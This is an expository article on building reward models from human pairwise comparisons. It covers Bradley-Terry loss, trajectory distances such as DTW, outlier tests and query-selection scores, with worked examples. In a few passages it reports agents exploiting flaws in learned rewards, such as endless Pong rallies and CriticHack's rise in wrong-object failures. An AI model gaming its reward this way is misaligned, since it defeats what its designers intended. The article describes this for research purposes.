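# Selecting and cleaning the comparisons used to train reward models from human preferences

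## Learning a reward model from comparisons, and where selection and cleaning come in

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. In a simple game, a programmer can write the rule that calculates the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version could reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

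A reward model replaces the hand-written rule with a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to human judgements about recorded behaviour. It gives each behaviour a score, and the agent learns from the scores. The judgements take time to collect and some are wrong, so researchers must decide which behaviours to use, which pairs to show people and which answers to keep.

### Why people compare behaviours and do not score them

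Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that even experts often find it hard to demonstrate the best movement when teaching a robot with many joints. They also argue that people cannot reliably score a robot's movement, because it is not obvious what number a particular movement deserves.

Judges use rating scales differently, so one person may give a 3 out of 5 where another gives a 4. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured this effect with 150 Chinese paintings of three kinds. Five experts for each kind scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between the resulting rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The gap tended to be larger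 for more subjective qualities, which suggests that comparisons help most where judges share no standard. Judging paintings is very different from judging robot movements, but Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a comparison carries only one bit of information and doesn't let a labeller report that both behaviours are bad. People in their user study gave about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Rating was probably faster partly because it requires watching one clip instead of two.

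Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) also question whether comparisons should be preferred to other kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, they simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and found that other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. However, their simulated ratings all came from one fixed scale, so the experiment left out the disagreement over scales that makes human ratings unreliable.

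### From answers to a reward

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of where the robot and the objects around it were at each moment (the states) and what the robot did next (the actions). A segment is a short clip of a trajectory. A query is a pair of segments or whole trajectories, and the labeller is the person who says which of the two is better.

Christiano and colleagues showed labellers pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and labellers took three to five seconds on average to answer. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Labellers could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them. The researchers left the pairs that labellers could not compare out of the data.

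The reward model gives a reward r to every step, and the score R of segment A is the sum over its k steps:

R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ)

Here s is a state and a is an action. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two such scores into the probability that the labeller prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often one will beat the other. The objection about bad clips has the same mathematical basis. Adding 100 to the score of every segment changes no prediction,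 so no number of comparisons can show whether the whole set is good or bad.

To fit the reward model, researchers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the answers:

Loss = − Σ [ y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A) ]

The sum runs over all answered queries. The value of y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and ½ for a tie. In the example, an answer of A adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer of B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which tends to raise the scores of the chosen segments relative to the rejected ones.

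Wrong answers to easy queries add the most to the loss. If A scores 5 and B scores 0, a labeller who presses the wrong key adds about 5.01, sixteen times as much as the correct answer added in the closer case. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5%, so a single mistake adds at most about 3.

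The method has changed little since. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same sum of rewards, the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same kind of loss. Reward models for language models also use the formula, with two written answers to the same prompt replacing the two segments (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*).

### The training loop

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Training goes round a loop:

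1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. A selection rule picks queries from them.
3. A person answers.
4. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. The agent retrains its policy to earn a high score from the new reward model, and the loop starts again with the new behaviour.

Earlier researchers had tried this on small problems, often with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with deep neural networks. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no existing reward function, using 900 queries in less than an hour.

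Queries need to be gathered repeatedly during training. When the researchers gathered them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what the model had missed. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which produced endless rallies. A reward model needs answers about the agent's current behaviour, so the set of possible queries keeps changing as training goes on.

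### The order of decisions

Nobody can ask every question. A pool of N segments contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so methods set a budget of comparisons for each round, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains. A thousand segments make 499,500 pairs. At four seconds each, one labeller would need about 555 hours. Getting from the recordings to a usable set of answers can involve eight decisions:

1. Build the candidate pool, which is the set of all queries that the system could ask at a given moment.
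2. Represent each trajectory as a vector, a list of numbers such as its duration, its path length and its average speed.
3. Remove outliers, the trajectories that lie far from the others under a stated distance or feature.
4. Cluster the remaining trajectories, so that similar ones share a group.
5. Score the candidate queries with an acquisition function, a formula that ranks them before anyone answers. One such formula measures how much several reward models disagree about a pair.
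6. Choose which queries to ask, singly or in batches.
7. Ask the labeller.
8. Filter the answers, and drop or correct those that look wrong.

The vectors affect the sorting and also limit what the model can learn from each answer. Biyik and colleagues model the score of a trajectory as a weighted sum of its features, w·φ, where φ is the vector and w holds the labeller's weight for each feature. The Bradley–Terry probability is then 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), where ψ is the difference φ(A) − φ(B), so an answer gives information about w only through ψ. If two trajectories have identical features, ψ is zero, the predicted probability is one half for every possible w, and the model learns nothing from the answer. The same happens when the trajectories differ only in something that the features omit, even if the labeller cares about it a great deal.

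Projects often skip some of these decisions or reorder them. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) made most of them when they built a system for labelling videos of a robot arm putting cans into bins. They replayed recorded actions in a simulation and kept only the successful attempts. They discarded attempts in which the gripper strayed beyond the tables, along with human demonstrations longer than eight seconds, the longest time that any machine-generated attempt took. They applied these simple cleaning rules before computing features. As a result, labellers never saw a failed attempt and had no chance to favour a careful movement that took longer than eight seconds.

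The final pool held 636 trajectories. Lyu and colleagues described each one by features of safety, efficiency and task quality, measured the distances between them and grouped them into clusters. The system first showed labellers pairs from clusters they had not yet seen, because people in an earlier study had wanted to start with clearly different pairs while working out their criteria. After roughly every ten new pairs, it repeated an old one. If the second answer contradicted the first, the system suggested a rest. In a study with 42 people, those who used the system answered more consistently than those who used a plain interface.

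Of the 636 trajectories, 416 came from human demonstrations and 220 from machines, but people supplied all the labels. A human demonstration is treated like any other recording, and a labeller can prefer the machine's attempt. Some recent work replaces the human labeller as well. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to make the comparisons.

### Simulated labellers

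Most experiments on selecting queries use a program, called a simulated labeller, instead of people. The researchers take a task whose true reward they know and hide that reward from the agent. The program adds up the true reward in each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. In *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for this field, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) justify this practice by saying that real people are too slow for comparing many algorithms and that a known reward lets researchers measure exactly how well the trained agent does.

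Perfect answers are unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues also built flawed labellers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the query. Another follows the Bradley–Terry formula with every score multiplied by a constant β, so it errs mostly when the scores are close. If two segments have scores of 2 and 1, it chooses the worse one 27% of the time when β is 1 and less than 1% of the time when β is 5. Other versions skip queries when both segments are poor, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a segment. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong.

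In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts answered 12.8% of ordinary pairwise queries wrongly, judged by the true reward of the task. Christiano and colleagues compared human answers on robot tasks with those of a program that used the true reward, and found that the human answers ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. People did better than the program on one task, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers' instruction to favour clips in which the robot stood upright was a useful hint.

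Adding an error rate is not enough to make a simulation realistic, because a program can still rank two nearly identical clips by a tiny difference in reward, and it can do so repeatedly without fatigue. A selection rule that favours such pairs may therefore look better in simulation than it would with people.

### Two measures of success

Researchers evaluate the reward model directly or through the policy trained with it. For the reward model, Razin and colleagues measure accuracy, defined as the share of pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Others compute the correlation between learned and true rewards. For the policy, Lee and colleagues divide its average true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so 1 means that the two earned the same average. Where no true reward exists, as with the backflip, people have to watch the agent and judge.

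The two measures are sometimes correlated. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks with reward models of varying accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward models' accuracy on held-out recordings and the policies' performance. Their reward models predicted progress scores from 1 to 5, and their agents started from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Metz and colleagues, whose agents learned entirely from the reward model, found only a weak relationship. On the Ant task, a reward model that correlated well with the true reward produced a poor policy, while on a simulated humanoid, some agents came near expert level even though the correlation with the true reward was low.

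There are two theoretical explanations. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate model can still give almost equal scores to everything the policy is currently likely to do. The policy then gets very little signal about how to improve. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue that as the policy improves its score, it moves towards behaviour that was rare in the data, where the reward model may be badly wrong. They prove that a low enough error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic datasets on which the policy can still turn out badly.

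Selection can widen this gap because it determines which behaviours the reward model learns about. A selection rule that raises accuracy on held-out pairs from the pool it selects from may still leave the model inaccurate on the behaviours the agent tries next.

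## Measuring distance between trajectories and dealing with outliers

Two recordings of a robot arm moving a can may follow the same path at different speeds. They are close together if distance is based on path, but far apart if it is based on duration. Whether trajectories count as similar, or as outliers, therefore depends on the distance chosen. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines an outlier as a value that lies an abnormal distance from the others in a sample, and leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal.

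### Hand-written feature vectors

The simplest method measures the straight-line distance between the feature vectors of two trajectories. For a simulated lunar lander, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) uses eight features, including path length, total rotation, time taken and final vertical speed.

The choice of units can change which trajectories are closest. Suppose that movement A takes 5 seconds and covers 1.2 metres, B takes 6 seconds and covers 1.2 metres, and C takes 5 seconds and covers 2 metres. In seconds and metres, A is 1 away from B and 0.8 away from C. If the lengths are in centimetres, A is still 1 away from B but 80 away from C, so B becomes its nearest neighbour. Researchers usually avoid this problem by standardising each feature, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every feature then has about the same influence on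 the distance, even if labellers care about some more than others.

A short vector also loses the order of events and anything its designer did not think to measure. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a driving simulation. The researchers described each drive by four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers compared pairs of drives, and the researchers fitted one reward model per person. They then trained a neural network to learn a fifth feature from each person's answers. Accuracy on new pairs rose by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features already predicted best, which suggests that a fixed list of features suits some people much better than others.

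### Dynamic time warping

Another method compares two recordings moment by moment. The plain version pairs the first point with the first, the second with the second, and so on. *Simple Distances for Trajectories via Landmarks* (2018) explains that this requires equal numbers of points. A short delay can also make two identical movements look very different. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. One point may match several points in the other recording, but the matching cannot go backwards in time.

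Suppose two arms each lift a can, and a sensor records the can's height in centimetres at four moments. Recording A is 0, 2, 5, 5, and recording B is 0, 0, 3, 5 because the second arm starts late. Comparing them point by point gives differences of 0, 2, 2 and 0, which total 4. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead fills in a table with a cell for each pairing of a height from A with a height from B. Each cell holds the difference between its two heights plus the smallest of the totals in the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above to the left.

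| | B: 0 | B: 0 | B: 3 | B: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| A: 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A: 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| A: 5 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives the DTW distance, which is 1. Tracing the smallest totals back to the start pairs the first point of A with both zeros in B, the 2 with the 3 (the only pair whose values differ), and both fives in A with the single 5 in B.

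The delay no longer affects the distance. That helps if delays don't matter, but the distance would still be 1 if the second arm waited ten seconds before lifting, and a labeller might strongly dislike that wait. Very loose matching can also distort the comparison. *Experimental Comparison of Representation Methods and Distance Measures for Time Series Data* (2010) warns of "pathological matchings" and describes versions of DTW that limit the warping.

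DTW also violates the triangle inequality, since the distance from A to C can be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For example, if A = (0, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1, 1), the DTW distance is 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C, but 3 from A to C. Two trajectories can therefore both be close to a third and still be far from each other. *Review and Perspective for Distance Based Trajectory Clustering* (2015) compares four distances of this family and finds that only one, ERP, is a metric.

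Because DTW adds up real distances, a single faulty reading that is 50 centimetres off can add about that much to the total. Two related measures, LCSS and EDR, count only the points that lie further apart than a threshold, so the same fault counts once however large it is. *Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures* (2023) describes both as robust to noise for this reason. This helps when grouping recordings with small faults, but it makes the faults harder to find.

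### Learned embeddings

A neural network can also calculate the vector. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress a recording into a few numbers and rebuild the recording from them. These numbers are called an embedding, and nobody has to choose the features. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) argue in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* that such embeddings describe the physical behaviour well but may not capture what people care about. A large but harmless swing of the arm could affect the embedding more than a light bump against a glass.

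They trained an embedding on people's choices instead. Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot, by browsing up to 100 videos, sounds or head movements at a time and trying some of them out. For each set of options, the researchers separated what a person had tried from what the person had ignored. They then took two items from one group, A and P, and one item from the other, N, and trained the network to reduce this loss:

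Loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. If d(A, P) is 4, d(A, N) is 3 and α is 1, the loss is 2. The loss is zero when d(A, N) exceeds d(A, P) by at least α. In a second study with 42 other people, the embedding beat those trained without human choices on all four of the researchers' criteria, which included how well it captured preferences and how few interactions it needed.

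Trying something is weaker evidence than preferring it, since people sometimes try things because they look odd. The researchers also assumed that every behaviour in the pool completed the task. An embedding trained on such a pool has no examples of failure, so it may place a failed attempt next to a successful one.

### Three tests for outliers

A z-score measures how far a trajectory lies from the average on one feature. The formula is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the trajectory's value, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose eight trajectories last 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 14 seconds. The mean is 7 and the squared differences from it add up to 60, so σ is √(60/8), or about 2.74. The longest trajectory has a z-score of (14 − 7) / 2.74, or about 2.56.

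Many analysts use a cut-off of 3, which would not flag this trajectory even though it lasts twice as long as any other, because its own length raises σ. With σ calculated in this way, no z-score in a pool of n trajectories can exceed √(n − 1), so a cut-off of 3 never flags anything in a pool of ten or fewer. The box-plot rule that NIST describes is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data, which here are 5.25 and 7 seconds. It calls a value an extreme outlier if it is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than three times the gap between them. The upper limit is 7 + 3 × 1.75 = 12.25 seconds, and the 14-second trajectory exceeds it.

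Testing many features separately creates false alarms. If 636 ordinary trajectories had 11 independent, normally distributed features, a cut-off of 3 standard deviations on each feature would flag about 19 trajectories by chance. Separate tests can also miss odd combinations, such as a fast movement with a strong grip, even though each is common on its own.

A second test flags a trajectory if its average distance to, say, its five nearest neighbours is large. This can catch odd combinations of features, but one cut-off may not suit the whole pool. Suppose the trajectories in one group are about 1 apart and those in another are about 10 apart. A trajectory that lies 5 away from the tight group is unusual there, but a cut-off high enough to accept the loose group will also accept that trajectory.

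Density tests deal with this by comparing how closely packed the trajectories are around one trajectory with how closely packed they are around its neighbours. The trajectory in the example is five times further from its neighbours than they are from each other, so it has a low relative density.

All three tests can miss unusual trajectories that resemble each other. For example, twenty recordings from the same faulty sensor may form a dense group of their own. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) calls such groups collective outliers and distinguishes them from global outliers, which deviate from the rest of the data individually.

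### Four things that people call outliers

A trajectory can lie far from the others for very different reasons:

| What it is | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted recording | The sensor drops out and the gripper's position reads zero | Check the logs and the video |
| Infeasible motion | The gripper moves 40 centimetres between two frames | Check it against the robot's physical limits |
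| Rare but valid behaviour | The arm takes a long route around the other cans | Confirm that the task succeeded |
| Rare failure | The arm knocks over a can that it usually avoids | Check the outcome or the contact data |

Biyik and colleagues define a feasible trajectory as one that satisfies the system's dynamics, the rules by which actions change its state. At 20 frames a second, a jump of 40 centimetres between frames is a speed of 8 metres a second, which an engineer can compare with the arm's top speed. Such a jump can come from a simulator fault or from a learned model that predicts movements badly.

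Distance alone cannot distinguish the four cases, because each could produce a z-score of 4 on the same feature. NIST advises analysts to find out why an unusual value appeared, and whether similar values are likely to appear again, before they consider removing it. This advice suits reward learning, because a broken sensor reveals nothing about the robot's behaviour, while an agent that is still exploring will probably knock over more cans.

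### How the FARPLS project built its pool

Lyu and colleagues started from a public set of recordings called robomimic, in which a robot arm moves a single can. They added five more cans at random positions, replayed the recorded actions and applied the rules for success, workspace and duration described in the previous section. The rules affected the sources very unevenly:

| Source of the recordings | Available | Kept |
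|---|---|---|
| Proficient human demonstrators | 200 | 200 |
| Mixed group of human demonstrators | 300 | 117 |
| Successful halves of success–failure pairs | 100 | 99 |
| Machine-generated | 3,900 | 220 |

The pool of 636 therefore contains every recording from the proficient demonstrators but only 39% of those from the mixed group. None of the rules used to remove the other recordings is a statistical outlier test.

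To choose the features, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people about how they judged the videos. All of them named safety or efficiency as a top priority, and some ignored specialised engineering measures. The researchers settled on 11 features, grouped under safety (collisions, distances and contact force), efficiency (speed, path length, time and power use) and task quality (smoothness of movement and how the gripper holds the can).

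They recorded the features of each group at every step of a trajectory and calculated the DTW distance between every two trajectories, separately for each group. This produced three tables of distances, which they averaged before clustering:

D = (w₁ × D_safety + w₂ × D_efficiency + w₃ × D_quality) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

All three weights were equal, so if two trajectories are 12 apart in safety and 3 apart in each of the other two groups, their overall distance is 6. Equal weights give the groups equal influence only if the three tables have similar ranges. If safety distances run up to 1,000 and the others only up to 10, the overall distance depends almost entirely on safety.

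Lyu and colleagues also calculated z-scores, but used them to inform labellers, not to delete trajectories. For each trajectory in a pair, the interface finds the feature with the largest absolute z-score and shows where its value falls within the whole pool. The idea is that such features are distinctive and deserve attention. But every trajectory has a most unusual feature, even if its largest z-score is only 0.6, so the display can draw attention to differences that hardly matter.

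The project collected too few labels to train and test a reward model, so it provides no evidence on whether its cleaning rules would have made one better or worse.

### The case for removing outliers

Corrupted trajectories waste labels. If 5% of the trajectories in a pool are corrupted, a random pair contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Out of 700 labeled pairs, about 68 would include a corrupted trajectory.

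Outliers also distort the distances between good recordings. In the earlier example, the 14-second trajectory raises the standard deviation of the durations from 0.76 to 2.74. After standardising, a two-second difference between ordinary trajectories becomes 0.73 instead of 2.65, so duration has much less influence on which trajectories look alike. An extreme trajectory can also shift the centre of a cluster towards itself.

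Selection rules can make the waste worse, because many of them favour examples the model is uncertain about. A model may stay uncertain about a corrupted recording no matter how many labels it gets.

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of removing outliers before training a reward model on comparisons. That would require training one reward model on the full pool and another on the cleaned pool, with the same labeller, selection rule and number of queries. The closest evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Karamcheti and colleagues tested eight methods for choosing which examples to label, using five models and four datasets, and found little or no improvement over choosing at random. The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the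 picture or knowing outside facts.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained a model on the whole labelled pool and recorded how confident it was in each correct answer and how much that confidence varied during training. They removed the examples with the lowest product of these two numbers and ran the selection methods again. With half the pool removed, the methods matched random choice using as little as a half or a third of the labels. The advantage was smaller with 25% removed and smaller still with 10% removed.

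This procedure can't save labels, because it needs a label for every example before it can select which ones to remove. The researchers used it to diagnose the problem and did not propose it as a cleaning method. Their result supports removing examples that a model cannot learn from, which could include corrupted recordings. It is weak evidence for removing rare failures, because people can often judge those easily and a reward model can learn from the answers.

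### The case for keeping rare failures

If a reward model's training data contains no examples of a certain kind of failure, the model has no evidence for how to score it. Suppose a trajectory loses one point for every second and gains w points for every collision, where w is unknown and should be negative. If no trajectory in the pool contains a collision, the collision term is zero in every comparison, so the labellers' answers fit w = +10 as well as w = −10. An agent trained with w = +10 would learn to hit things. A neural network doesn't have a single weight for collisions, but it would also lack evidence for how to score them.

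*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, makes the same point about models that judge whether a robot has succeeded. Such a model can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless it can tell from the instruction that the robot chose the wrong object or destination. The survey also cites an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a policy against a fixed reward model raised both the success rate and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

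Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Robometer* that when a reward model is in use, exploring agents and accumulated errors often produce failures far from anything in the training data. They therefore built a set of more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and deliberately kept many failed attempts. They did not have to label the pairs by hand, because they paired successful attempts with failed ones at the same task and marked the successful one as better. They also made artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work.

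Their model was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. It also differed from those models in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to training on failures. But the researchers report that performance improved further as they added more failed and mediocre attempts. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) goes further by training a reward model on descriptions of each failure, including its type, its outcome and whether the robot recovered.

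Keeping failures in the pool doesn't guarantee that labellers will see them. If 2% of the trajectories are failures, only about 4% of random pairs include one, which is roughly four pairs in a session of 105. A designer who wants the reward model to learn about failures may have to reserve some queries for them. A few may be enough for an obvious failure, since labellers will tend to agree that it is worse.

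### What the pool should contain

The right mix depends on how people will use the reward model. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to rank candidate behaviours correctly when it is used to choose among them, whereas in policy training an agent searches for behaviours that score highly. A pool of successful attempts is therefore reasonable when a user picks a style from a fixed library of working behaviours, as with the Kuri robot. It is much riskier when an agent learns from the scores and can invent behaviours that nobody included.

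Variety among trajectories can come from differences in aim as well as skill. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* generated ten random reward functions for the lunar lander, trained a policy on each and recorded 100 trajectories per policy. The 1,000 trajectories included landings that were good by one standard and poor by another.

Katz and colleagues used a similar idea to keep their queries realistic. A rule that selected only the most informative pair had produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. They replaced it with a method that picks two plausible sets of preferences and shows the best drive for each. This made the options more sensible, but such a method is also less likely to show bad driving that no plausible set of preferences would favour.

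A pool can also be too uniform because all its trajectories are good. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, encountered this problem with an agent that plans its movements. The planner proposes many action sequences, predicts the result of each with a learned model of the environment, and scores the results with the current reward model. It then proposes new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. By the last round, the proposals are very similar to each other.

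If all the queries came from the last round, labellers would have to choose between nearly identical movements, and their answers could be unreliable. Liu and colleagues therefore saved some high-scoring trajectories from the last round and some lower-scoring ones from every earlier round. The lower-scoring trajectories took no extra work to generate, because the planner had already produced them.

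In a simple maze, with 60 queries, their agent reached 100% success after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, an earlier method without a planner, needed 200. But the new method had already used 1,000 runs to learn how the maze worked, compared with 150 preparatory runs for PEBBLE. The methods also differ in much more than their pools, and the researchers did not test a version that used only the final round. Their simulated labeller made no mistakes and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards, so the experiment could not show whether people would answer more reliably with the more varied pool.

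## Which comparison would teach the reward model most

A query is informative if its answer is likely to change what the reward model predicts. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes active learning as generating the queries that reveal the most about the reward function, and notes that researchers have proposed several ways to measure this. These measures can rank the same queries very differently.

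Most of them start from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible reward model. If the score of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ, the belief covers the possible values of w. Bayes' rule updates it after each answer:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer given w)

A computer cannot store a probability for every possible w, so researchers draw samples from the belief and calculate with those. For neural networks, they often use an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same answers.

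Suppose an ensemble has three members, each with a probability of 1/3. For one query, all three predict that the labeller will choose A with probability 0.5. If the labeller chooses A, each member stays at 1/3 because their predictions were the same. For a second query, the members predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the labeller chooses A, the members' probabilities become 7%, 33% and 60%. A good acquisition function should rank the second query higher because the members' predictions differ.

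### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose driving queries by how much of the belief each answer would remove. The belief starts with a total volume of 1, and an answer reduces that volume by multiplying each part of the belief by a probability. If p̄ is the average probability, over the belief, that the labeller chooses A, then answer A removes a volume of 1 − p̄ and answer B removes p̄.

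Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the score as the smaller of the two:

Volume removal = min(1 − p̄, p̄)

The chosen query therefore removes at least this much on average over the belief, whichever answer the labeller gives. To calculate the score, a program draws samples of w (Bıyık and Sadigh use 1,000), predicts the answer to each candidate query with every sample, and averages the predictions. The score is highest, at ½, when p̄ is ½. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the correct reward faster than methods that did not choose or generate their own queries.

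The rule works like a binary search, so it can produce questions that people cannot answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose user wants it to move at some unknown speed between 0 and 10 metres a second. To split the range in half, the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres a second, which look the same.

They also prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score, since p̄ is then exactly ½, even though the answer teaches the model nothing. In practice, the search for the best query often gets stuck on other pairs before it finds identical trajectories. The researchers argue that volume removal works well only because of this, so a more thorough search would produce worse questions.

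The proof assumes Bradley–Terry probabilities. To sample faster, Bıyık and Sadigh approximate them with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) for answer A and min(1, exp(−w·ψ)) for answer B, where ψ is the difference between the two trajectories' feature vectors. Both approximations equal 1 when the trajectories are identical, so a program that also used them to score queries would give an identical pair a score of zero.

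### Mutual information

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with mutual information, also called information gain. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability p, the entropy of whether it happens is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90% chance has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the amount by which the labeller's answer should reduce the entropy of the belief, on average:

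Mutual information = H(w) − average of H(w given the answer)

Three equally likely ensemble members have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Suppose they predict that the annotator will choose A with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An answer of A changes the members' own probabilities to 7%, 33% and 60%, which have an entropy of 1.231 bits. An answer of B gives the same figures in reverse order, so the query provides 1.585 − 1.231, or about 0.35 bits of information. When all three members predict 0.5, their probabilities don't change and the query provides 0 bits.

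Calculated this way, the score would require a separate update of the belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. An equivalent formula needs only the predictions:

Mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction of sample or ensemble member i. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward function were known. For predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.65 bits, the average of 0.47, 1 and 0.47. The difference is again 0.35 bits. This takes about as much computation as volume removal, because both need one prediction per sample for each query.

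Identical trajectories make both terms equal to 1, so their mutual information is 0, the lowest possible value. Nearly identical pairs score close to 0.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching among obstacles. They simulated labellers with 100 random sets of weights, and each method chose from 500,000 random queries. Mutual information recovered the weights faster on all four tasks. In a study of driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, 15 people each answered 15 queries from each method. They preferred the behaviour learned from the mutual-information queries. Bıyık and colleagues therefore used mutual information in their later work on batches.

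The method picks one query at a time without planning ahead, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it needs at most about three times as many queries as the best sequence to obtain at least 95% of the information that sequence provides. The proof assumes a finite set of possible queries and no sampling error.

They also use mutual information to decide when to stop asking queries. Each query carries a penalty, measured in bits, and the system stops when no query is expected to provide more information than its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal for total information minus total penalties, because earlier answers can only reduce the information expected from the remaining queries. A designer still has to set the penalty by judging how many bits would justify a labeller's time.

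### Entropy sampling and ensemble variance

Entropy sampling is a simpler score that ranks queries by H(p̄) alone. It doesn't need an ensemble, because it can use a single network's prediction. For pairs, it ranks queries in the same order as volume removal if both use the same p̄, since both scores depend only on how close p̄ is to ½. Like volume removal, it therefore gives identical trajectories the highest score.

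Ensemble variance measures how far the members' predictions spread around their average:

Variance = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

This requires a prediction from every member. Identical trajectories score 0, because every member predicts ½. The table compares the four scores for several sets of predictions:

| Predictions | Volume removal | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
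| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.354 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.079 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.148 |

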